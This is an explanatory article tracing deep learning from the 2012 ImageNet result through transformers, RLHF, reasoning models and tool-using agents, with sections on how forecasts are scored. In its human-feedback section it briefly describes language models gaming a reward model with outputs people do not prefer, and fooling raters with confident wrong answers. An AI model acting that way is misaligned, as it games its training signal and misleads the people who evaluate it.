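# The pace of deep learning since the 2012 ImageNet result, and how forecasts of it have held up

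## The 2012 ImageNet result, and how progress and forecasts are measured

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains neural networks with many layers. Neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Deep learning became the main approach in AI after 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network now known as AlexNet. Later deep learning systems translate, write text and software, and carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers, professional forecasters and companies have made many predictions about how fast this progress would be, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check many of them. Checking them requires a way to measure AI systems, which the 2012 contest illustrates, and a way to score forecasts, which comes from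 meteorology.

### The contest and its rules

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs organised by the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a lexical database of English. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the contest. From 2010 they ran an annual competition on part of the collection. In 2012 entrants received 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, plus 50,000 validation images for checking their systems during development. They then had to label 100,000 test images, for which the organisers kept the correct labels hidden.

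A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) likens the ImageNet benchmark to a closed-book exam. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) argues that the competition mattered more than the size of the dataset, because every group trained on the same data and faced the same test. PASCAL VOC, the contest's main predecessor, had also given every group the same data and test, with 20 kinds of object and roughly 20,000 images.

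Paid online workers supplied the labels by voting on whether a photograph showed a given object. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand they found five wrong labels, far too few to matter at the error rates of the time. A more awkward problem was that each image carried only one label, while many photographs contain several things. A system that answers "apple" for a picture of a strawberry and an apple has made no real mistake, even if the official label is "strawberry". The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five guesses matches the label:

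error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of test images, and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j on image i is right and 1 if it is wrong. Five random guesses among 1,000 categories would give an error of 99.5%. The organisers also tried a stricter version with one guess, but it ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 they used only the top-5 figure. The figure measures a fairly narrow skill, naming an object in a photograph from the web, with 120 breeds of dog among the possible answers.

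### How entrants worked before 2012

The winning entries of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. A program first computed features, numerical summaries of the image that vision researchers had designed by hand. SIFT, a very common one, describes a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. In the second stage, the only one that learned from the training images' labels, a classifier (usually a linear support vector machine) set how much weight to give each feature for each category.

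The entrants' descriptions on the ImageNet (2012) results page show how much craft went into this. The University of Oxford's team computed SIFT descriptors and colour statistics for patches all over each image, at several scales, and pooled them into Fisher vectors, which are summaries about 135,000 numbers long. A linear classifier for each category then scored the result. In a side contest on telling dog breeds apart, a University of Jena team wanted to locate the dogs' heads but had no training data for heads, so its program searched for circles that might be eyes and noses and treated three circles in a triangle as a head. The team reported that this failed on dark fur and in bad light.

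Such methods were improving, though slowly. The winner's top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

### What a neural network is, and what AlexNet combined

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the outcome to the next layer. AlexNet took the raw pixel values of a photograph as input and produced a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. What it could do depended on the values of its 60 million weights, or parameters.

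Training is the search for good weights. The weights start as small random numbers, so the network's first answers are worthless. The training program runs a batch of labelled images through the network and compares the output with the correct labels. It then uses backpropagation to compute how a small change in each weight would alter the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and moves on to the next batch. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet in batches of 128 images and went through the training set about 90 times, which comes to about 900,000 rounds of adjustment (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). The network learns its features through this process, without anyone designing them. After training, AlexNet's first layer contained detectors for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour.

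Backpropagation and much of the enthusiasm for networks of this kind date from the 1980s, but networks with many layers were very hard to train at the time. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* attributes this, in a prologue to its 2017 reprint, to a lack of labelled data and computing power. AlexNet, the network described in the paper, had both, and used several techniques that made a network of its size workable.

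Five of AlexNet's eight layers were convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small window of the image, and the same weights apply at every position, so the network can detect a pattern wherever it appears. This design needs far fewer weights than connecting every unit to every pixel. AlexNet's first layer slid 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, across the image in steps of four pixels. Training still required too much computation for ordinary processors, so the team used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips for rendering images that do many simple calculations in parallel. The network did not fit in the three gigabytes of memory on one card, so the team split it across two. Training took five to six days.

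Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the rectified linear unit first among the unusual features of their design. Networks had typically used functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens for large inputs. Where the curve is flat, changing a weight barely changes the output, so learning slows. The rectified linear unit computes max(0, x), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a test on a smaller network and an easier dataset, a network using it reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one using the hyperbolic tangent.

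The network could still overfit, meaning it would fit the peculiarities of its training images and do badly on new ones, because 1.2 million images were few for 60 million weights. The team enlarged the training set with shifted crops and mirror images. It also used dropout, then a very recent technique from the same laboratory. At every training step, each unit in two of the layers was switched off with a probability of one half, so that no unit could come to depend on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

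Most of these parts existed before 2012, and other people had built the dataset. Until shortly before then, labelled image collections held tens of thousands of pictures. In the epilogue to the reprint, the winners named ImageNet as the essential missing ingredient.

### The margin

The Toronto team entered under the name SuperVision. The 15.3% figure people usually quote comes from one of its entries that used extra training data. The runner-up was a University of Tokyo team named ISI.

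| System | Top-5 error, 2012 |
|---|---|
| ISI: hand-designed features, linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet network (validation images) | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks, contest data only | 16.4% |
| Average of seven networks, two of them first trained on a larger ImageNet release | 15.3% |

On a like-for-like comparison, SuperVision's error rate was 16.4% against ISI's 26.2%, or about 9,750 fewer mistakes on 100,000 images. A single network trained only on the contest data was already eight points ahead of ISI. Averaging several networks lowered the error a little, and extra data lowered it a little further. In the ImageNet organisers' later analysis, SuperVision beat ISI on nearly all categories, not just a few easy ones.

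The three best teams with hand-designed features finished within a point of one another in 2012, with error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%, and none matched the previous year's winner. The two years are hard to compare, because the organisers replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds for 2012. One of the three teams also reported a gain of about two points from better training, so their approach may still have been improving. Still, the jump to AlexNet was about four times the improvement between the first two contests. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification task.

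### Capability, method and impact

A forecast about AI can concern what systems will be able to do (capability), which technique will do it (method), or how much people will use the result and with what effect (impact). "The winning top-5 error will be below 10% by 2014" is a capability forecast, and it would have been correct, since the winner that year had an error of 6.7%. Someone who made it in 2012 because they expected better hand-designed features would have been right about capability but wrong about method. That would have been a natural mistake, since by the winners' account most vision researchers then thought careful hand design was indispensable. Another person might have foreseen both the error rate and the use of neural networks but been badly wrong about how soon hospitals would let such a system read their scans, which also depends on price, law, liability and habit.

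The AlexNet paper contains forecasts about both capability and method. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". As a forecast of capability, this held up well. The 2017 epilogue reports that error had fallen by a further factor of three by 2015, although it credits additional layers and many technical advances along with better hardware, so waiting alone was not enough. The researchers also expected unsupervised pre-training, which means training a network on unlabelled data before labelled data, to help. This forecast about method is harder to judge because they did not specify a field or a date. The epilogue does not mention the technique among the causes of the later gains. Learning from unlabelled data did become central some years afterwards, but first in language models.

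Their capability forecast could be checked against a benchmark, which is an advantage of capability forecasts in general. Method forecasts are harder to check because people can disagree about what counts as the same technique. Impact forecasts need economic data, which arrive late and can be hard to attribute to one cause.

### Medians, calibration and the Brier score

Surveys and forecasting contests usually report the median forecast, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people expect a milestone in 2025, 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2200, the median is 2040, but the average is 2071 because one answer is so late. The median is less affected by such outliers, but it does not show how far apart the answers are. An individual forecaster's median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. If that year is 2040, the forecaster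 sees a 50% chance that the event will happen later or never, so the forecast would not be refuted just because the event had not happened by then.

The same goes for probabilities in general. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, they may have been perfectly sensible. One has to look at many forecasts together, after the questions have resolved, meaning that the outcomes are known. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which they gave 70% happened about 70% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities they used. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, a tutorial from 2025, has an example with 64 forecasts:

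| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

This forecaster is fairly well calibrated in the middle of the probability range but overconfident at the ends. Two of the eight events they called impossible happened.

Calibration is not enough, however. Of the 64 events 30 happened, and a forecaster who answered 47% every time would have had excellent calibration and told nobody anything. The Brier score also takes account of how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for the United States Weather Bureau. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome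 o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the last two happen. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the Brier score is their average, (0.01 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.09. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score, so readers need to know which scale a published score uses to interpret it.

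The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome so that forecasters can expect the best score when they report what they believe. Brier complained that, under the existing scoring systems, weather forecasters could instead announce whatever would score well. Lower Brier scores are better. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.30 if they exaggerate to 100%. Without the squaring, they would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve their expected score.

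A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions were, so it needs a baseline. The forecaster in Kolassa's table scores 0.199. Forecasting 47%, the overall frequency, every time would have scored 0.249. The difference is a gain of 0.061 for telling likelier events from less likely ones, minus a penalty of 0.012 for imperfect calibration (the figures are rounded). Anyone can score close to zero on questions whose answers are nearly certain, so comparing two forecasters is fair only if they answered the same questions.

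A single outcome can also change the score a lot when there are few events. If the 10% event in the three-event example had also happened, the score would have gone from 0.09, which is very good, to 0.36, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

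## How the methods changed, from image classifiers to agents

AlexNet could only assign a photograph to one of 1,000 categories. The leading systems of 2026 write text and software, and use other programs to carry out long tasks. In between, researchers changed the layout of their networks several times and also changed what they trained the networks to do. Much of AlexNet survived these changes, and scores for forecasts about methods depend partly on how much weight the surviving parts are given.

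### Deeper image networks, 2012–2015

After 2012, image researchers mostly added layers. By 2015 the leading ImageNet results came from networks 16 to 30 layers deep, and simply adding more had stopped helping. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, tested ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers. With one guess per image, the 18-layer network got 27.94% of the validation images wrong and the 34-layer network 28.54%. The deeper network also did worse on its training images, so overfitting could not explain the result.

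The result was odd because a better solution had to exist. Extending a trained 18-layer network with 16 layers that pass their input on unchanged gives a 34-layer network that performs exactly as well, but the training procedure did not find a solution that good.

The team's remedy was the residual connection, a shortcut that carries a block's input around the block and adds it to the output:

y = F(x) + x

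Here x is the input to a block of two or three layers, F(x) is what those layers compute, and y is the input to the next block. The layers only have to learn a change to x. If a block does best by passing its input on unchanged, training can push its weights towards zero, which is much easier than getting several non-linear layers to reproduce their input. The shortcut adds no weights and almost no computation. It cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.03% but barely changed the 18-layer network's, at 27.88%, so the gain came from making the extra layers useful.

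Kaiming He and colleagues went on to train a network of 152 layers, and a combination of several residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. At the time, nobody had a settled explanation for why very deep ordinary networks trained poorly. He's team measured the error signal in ordinary networks and found that it did not fade on its way back through the layers, so fading was an unlikely cause. They guessed that deep ordinary networks learn extremely slowly, and left the question open.

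### Recurrent networks for translation, 2014–2016

An image network takes an input of fixed size, but sentences vary in length and a translation is often longer or shorter than the original. Translation programs of the early 2010s assembled their output from tables of phrase pairs, using many small components that engineers tuned separately. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le replaced all of these components with two recurrent networks.

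A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at each word from the new word and the previous state. The first network read the whole English sentence and passed only its final state, 8,000 numbers, to the second network. The second network computed a probability for each of 80,000 French words as the first word of the translation. It then took the chosen word as input and computed probabilities for the next word, continuing until it produced an end marker. At each step, the program kept a few of the likeliest partial translations. Both networks used long short-term memory (LSTM), a design from the 1990s with gates that control what the state keeps, because simple recurrent networks have trouble linking words that are far apart.

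Much of this work was trial and error. "Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" (2014) reports that feeding in the English words in reverse order raised the score from 25.9 to 30.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The researchers thought this helped by bringing the first words of the English sentence and its translation closer together, but said they had no complete explanation.

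Five such networks, with their predictions averaged, scored 34.81 on a standard English-to-French test, against 33.30 for a phrase-based baseline. The best existing system scored 37.0, but the new method had come close with a small vocabulary and little tuning, and Google developed the approach into a product. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports roughly 60% fewer translation errors than the company's phrase-based system on several popular language pairs, as judged by human raters.

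### Attention and the transformer, 2014–2017

In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that compressing a whole sentence into one vector (a list of numbers) limited translation quality. In their tests, an ordinary pair of recurrent networks did much worse as sentences got longer. Their alternative kept a separate vector for every English word. Before producing each French word, the network scored all these vectors for relevance, converted the scores into weights that add up to one, and took the weighted average, a procedure called attention. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", most of the weight went first to "Area" and then moved back one word at a time.

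With otherwise equal training, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75. A version that trained for longer reached 28.45, still behind the phrase-based system's 33.30, mainly because its vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words per language. On sentences without unknown words, it scored slightly higher than the phrase-based system, 36.15 to 35.63. The bottleneck may have been less strict than Bahdanau and colleagues supposed, since Sutskever's team had handled long sentences well by reversing the order of the input words, a trick that attention made unnecessary.

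Recurrent networks were still slow. They cannot compute the state at word 50 before they have the state at word 49, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once is idle much of the time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network that keeps attention but removes recurrence.

In a transformer, the words of a sentence attend to one another. The network first turns each word into a vector and adds numbers that encode its position, because attention by itself ignores word order. It then multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get a query (what the word is looking for), a key (what it offers to other words' queries) and a value (what it passes on). With all the queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the formula is:

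Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

In an example with invented numbers, the sentence "the cat slept" has keys of length dₖ = 4, and the query of "slept" is (2, 0, 1, 1). The network multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, adds up the products for each key, and divides each sum by √4 = 2. It then applies the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

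| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| slept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |

The new vector for "slept" is 0.09 times the value of "the", plus 0.67 times the value of "cat", plus 0.24 times the value of "slept". It now contains information about who slept. The network computes the new vectors for all three words in a single matrix multiplication. Without dividing the scores, "cat" would have received a weight of 0.87. Keys in real networks have 64 numbers or more, and unscaled scores would be so large that nearly all the weight would fall on one word. The softmax is flat when that happens, so learning would stall.

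The original transformer ran eight attention calculations in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own matrices, so that they could capture different relations between words. A small feedforward network then processed each word's vector separately. The transformer had six layers for processing the input and six for generating the output, with a residual connection around each part of a layer. The output layers blocked attention to later words in the output, so that the network could not use them when predicting a word.

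On English-to-German translation, the larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, two points above the best earlier system, which combined several networks. On English to French it scored 41.8 against 41.29. That half-point lead means little, because Sutskever's team had found that one system's score changed from 35.8 to 37.0 depending on how BLEU was computed. More notably, the transformer reached its French score with about a fiftieth of the computation of the best earlier system, training for three and a half days on eight GPUs.

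The design's drawback on long texts became clear later. An attention layer compares every word with every other, so its computation grows with n² × d, where n is the number of words and d is the length of their vectors. A recurrent layer's computation grows with n × d². With d = 512, as in the smaller 2017 model, an attention layer needs about a tenth as much computation as a recurrent layer on a 50-word sentence, but almost 200 times as much on a text of 100,000 words.

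### Learning from rewards, 2013–2017

Unlike translation networks, reinforcement learning programs have no correct answers to learn from. A program acts, occasionally receives a reward, and has to work out which actions led to it. Until about 2013, most successful programs of this kind relied on hand-designed features and a simple linear formula, partly because combining reinforcement learning with neural networks could make the program's estimates of future reward diverge.

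Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a convolutional network at the company DeepMind to play 1980s video games from the screen image. The input was the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network had one output for each joystick action, which estimated the total future score if the player took that action now, with later points counting a little less. After each action the training program computed a better estimate:

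target = r + γ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the change in score, s′ is the new screen, Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate for action a′ on that screen, and γ is a number slightly below one. Gradient descent then moved the old estimate towards the target. Successive frames look nearly the same, so to keep training stable, the program stored the last million moves and trained on random samples from them. It also chose some actions at random so that it would try new things.

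The same network design and settings beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. The approach long failed on a few other Atari games, and no program succeeded on a set of 57 until 2020, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

Go was harder because it has far too many possible continuations to search, and nobody had a good formula for judging a position. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, a program that used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. The team trained both networks on games between human experts and then on games the program played against itself. A search procedure used the networks to concentrate on promising lines. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0, which people had thought was at least a decade away.

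AlphaZero, the subject of Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped the human games. It started from random play and knew only the rules. A single network produced move probabilities p and a predicted result v, and training minimised

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the prediction with the actual result z. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards π, the choices the program made after searching ahead, so the network gradually learns to play more like the search. The last term keeps the weights θ small. After four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a leading program that used hand-designed evaluation. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest, while examining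 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

These methods depend on a fast simulator and an unambiguous score. Most tasks people care about have neither, and the next large advance came from another kind of training.

### Pretraining on text, 2018–2020

The supply of labelled data had come to limit progress on language tasks. A question-answering network needed thousands of questions with answers, and what it learned did not carry over to other tasks. Unlabelled text, however, cost almost nothing to collect. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI showed a way to use it in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), which introduced GPT.

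In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If the text is "the cat slept" and the network gives "slept" a 10% chance after "the cat", the loss is 2.3; at 50% it would be 0.7. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the whole collection of text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because any text supplies its own labels. GPT, a transformer with about 117 million parameters, was pretrained on some 7,000 unpublished books. After fine-tuning, a short second round of training on labelled examples for each task, it beat the best earlier results on nine of twelve language benchmarks.

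Devlin and colleagues at Google followed the same year with *BERT*. Their network learned to predict hidden words, about 15% of the text, from the context on both sides. BERT set new records on eleven tasks and for a while was the more popular of the two designs. It was good at classifying text and finding answers in it, but poorly suited to writing.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which changed how people used language models. It had 175 billion parameters and the same training objective as GPT. Users could put a few examples of a task into the input, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64% correctly with no examples and 71% with a few. The higher score matched the best models that were trained specifically for the test and, like GPT-3,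 could not look anything up. GPT-3 trailed specially trained models on many other tests, but a single model could now attempt all of them, and from then on most work on language started from a large pretrained model.

### Diffusion models for images, 2020–2022

Until about 2020, the best AI-generated images came from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network produces images while a second learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and each learns from the other's successes. The two networks were hard to keep in balance, and the first tended to settle on a few kinds of image that fooled the second.

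A diffusion model has one network and a plain prediction task. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had proposed the idea in 2015, and Ho, Jain and Abbeel made it work well in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). The training program takes a photograph x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at step 1,000, the last, when almost nothing of the photograph remains. The network takes the noisy picture xₜ and the step number t and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each of 1,000 steps, it uses the network to predict the noise in the picture and removes a little of it.

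In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol reported that their model scored 4.59 on a measure of distance from real photographs, against 6.95 for the best adversarial network they compared, on ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Diffusion was much slower, since each picture needed many passes through the network. Developers accepted the slower speed in exchange for stable training and more varied output, and in 2022 they used diffusion in the public text-to-image programs, with a language network that turned the user's description into an additional input. The first diffusion models used convolutional networks with some attention. In 2022, Peebles and Xie replaced these networks with a transformer, without changing the training method.

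### Training on human feedback, 2017–2022

A model that only predicts text gives likely continuations, which are often not what the user wants. When someone typed a question into GPT-3, it might reply with more questions, as on a list from the web. Nobody could write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people could compare two answers and pick the better one. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had already trained a model from such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of short clips.

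Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They first fine-tuned the model on answers that contractors had written. Next the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. Its loss for a pair of answers was

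−log σ(r_better − r_worse)

where r is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, imply a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to get high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. Without the penalty, a model can find strange outputs that the reward model rates highly and people do not.

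Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human ratings to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was trained in a closely related way. An evident weakness of this method is that confident but wrong answers can fool raters.

### Reasoning models, from 2024

A language model does the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do very little if it has to give the answer to a long calculation straight away. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that letting the model write down intermediate steps helps. Given eight worked examples, Google's largest language model solved 57% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 18% when the examples contained only answers. However, the model was imitating written solutions and had not been trained on which steps lead to correct results.

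OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was trained this way. It solved an average of 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method of its own in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1*.

For each problem, DeepSeek had the model write a group of complete solutions, without telling it how to reason. A simple program, rather than human raters, then checked the final answers and gave a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise, plus a small reward for the right format. Each solution's advantage was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one solution out of four was correct, it got an advantage of about +1.7 and the others got about −0.6. Training then made every token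 of the correct solution more likely and the tokens of the failed ones less likely.

When DeepSeek applied this training directly to the pretrained model, the model's score on the same mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps. Its output also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added written examples and further rounds of training for the released model. The method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

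Researchers disagree about how much the model learns at this stage. Yue and colleagues (2025) let models try each problem many times. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with hundreds of attempts, the models without this training solved as many problems or more. At least for the models of early 2025, the training seems mostly to have made good solutions more frequent, including some that the pretrained model would rarely have found.

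### Agents that use tools, 2025–2026

An agent is a model connected to a program that lets it do things a chat model cannot, such as look up a fact from this morning or run the code it has just written. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, like a web search or a command line. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and this repeats until the model marks the task as finished. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) described such a loop of reasoning, action and observation.

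Yang and colleagues showed what the loop adds when they built *SWE-agent* (2024) and tested it on real faults from public software projects. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3% of the faults when it received the likely relevant files and had to write a correction in one go, and 12.5% when it had commands for searching, editing and running the code. Long tasks still went badly, because a model trained on text had little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

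In 2025 companies began to train models while the models were using tools. OpenAI said it had trained deep research, a tool released that February that searches the web and writes reports, on tasks requiring a browser and a programming language, using the same reinforcement learning methods as o1. In this kind of training the reward depends on the outcome of a whole sequence of actions, much as it did for the Atari player, but the agent starts from a pretrained model instead of random weights.

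Agents also changed the balance between a network's input and output. The input may contain a code repository, tool descriptions and a long log of earlier steps, while the next output is often short. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, point to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a design for this imbalance. It uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading input and 16 billion when writing output.

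### What the large models of 2026 are built from

Companies reveal little about the design of their strongest closed models, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Tan and colleagues list the designs of eleven that ranked near the top on 22 September 2026. Two changes to the 2017 transformer are common among them.

Ten of the eleven use only a part of their parameters for each token, through mixture-of-experts layers. In the original transformer, a small network processes every token after each attention step. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score:

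y = x + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 384 experts in such a layer and runs eight of them for each token. It uses 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters per token, or about 3%. Such a model can store far more parameters than it has to compute with at each step. However, the router may send too many tokens to a few experts, so that the others learn little and the chips holding the busy experts delay the rest. Developers add corrections that distribute tokens more evenly.

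*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey written with the help of an AI coding tool, traces the mixture-of-experts method back to 1991, when all experts still ran for every input. A recurrent network with a sparse version, which ran only some experts for each input, was among the systems that the transformer beat in 2017, but other researchers soon put expert layers into transformers.

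The second departure concerns attention, whose cost on long texts had become a burden. Some models limit most layers to nearby tokens. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from Xiaomi, does this in 60 of its 70 attention layers. Others use layers that keep a running summary of fixed size. In the simplest form of such a layer, called linear attention, the summary is a matrix S that changes with each token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

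The network reads S by multiplying it with the current query. Memory no longer grows with the length of the text, but the layer cannot look up an individual earlier token because all of them have been blended together. This is a return to recurrence, in a form that allows parallel training. Designers usually combine such recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers. Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 model, for example, have three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

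Among the 58 documented model releases in the survey's wider inventory, such hybrids account for none of the 6 from 2022–2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024–2025 and 17 of the 27 from 2026. These figures overstate the return of recurrence because the survey also counts models that combine attention to nearby tokens with full attention as hybrids. Its authors, who work for Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, chose the models by hand. The survey describes five of the eleven top models as having recurrent layers. All eleven still have some layers that can look up individual earlier tokens, and one, K2-Horizon, uses full attention throughout.

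### Replacement or accumulation

| | AlexNet, 2012 | Transformer, 2017 | Large open models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main layers | Convolution | Attention | Attention, often with recurrent, local or expert layers |
| Residual connections | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learns from | Labelled photographs | Translated sentences | Unlabelled text, then human preferences and checkable answers |
| How weights change | Gradient descent with backpropagation | The same | The same |
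| Hardware | 2 GPUs | 8 GPUs | Large clusters of parallel chips |

People who worked in the field through these years could reasonably call this a succession of methods. Hand-designed image features, phrase tables, LSTM translators and adversarial networks each led their area and were then overtaken, mostly within a few years. The skills needed to build them lost much of their value. Training changed as well as network architecture, since learning from unlabelled text removed the need for the labels that had shaped earlier work. Anyone who planned in 2015 for recurrent networks to keep improving would have missed the main development of the following decade.

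One reason to think the methods accumulated is that new ones reuse parts of older ones. The 2017 transformer took attention from recurrent translators and residual connections from image networks, and it used the same rectified linear units and dropout as AlexNet. Accumulation is even clearer in training methods. A reasoning model starts from pretrained weights, usually also goes through training on human preferences, and becomes an agent when a program connects it to tools. Both surveys of current designs lean toward this view. Li describes the history of expert layers as a graph of dependencies rather than a series of generations, and Tan and colleagues find that different attention designs coexist. The company MiniMax went from a hybrid to full attention and then to a different hybrid. Tri Dao, who works on alternatives to attention, told the AI company Imbue (2024) that he hoped to augment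 the transformer in some settings, not replace it.

But both surveys look only at models in the transformer's lineage, so neither could have come out very differently. A survey of the methods translation programs used in 2014 and in 2018 would have found that one had replaced another. The constants in the table are also weaker evidence than they seem. Gradient descent and backpropagation were already in use in the 1980s, so by that standard nothing fundamental changed in 2012 either.

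Network architectures have replaced one another, although old ones sometimes return as components. Training methods have mostly accumulated since 2018, with each stage building on the weights from the one before. Gradient descent, backpropagation, large datasets and parallel chips have remained in use throughout. Whether a forecast about methods holds up can therefore depend on how specific it was. A forecast that neural networks trained by gradient descent would lead in 2026 was correct and, after 2012, fairly safe. A forecast that recurrent networks would lead in language looked right in 2016 and wrong by 2019, and has become slightly less wrong since.

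## Compute, data and efficiency behind the pace

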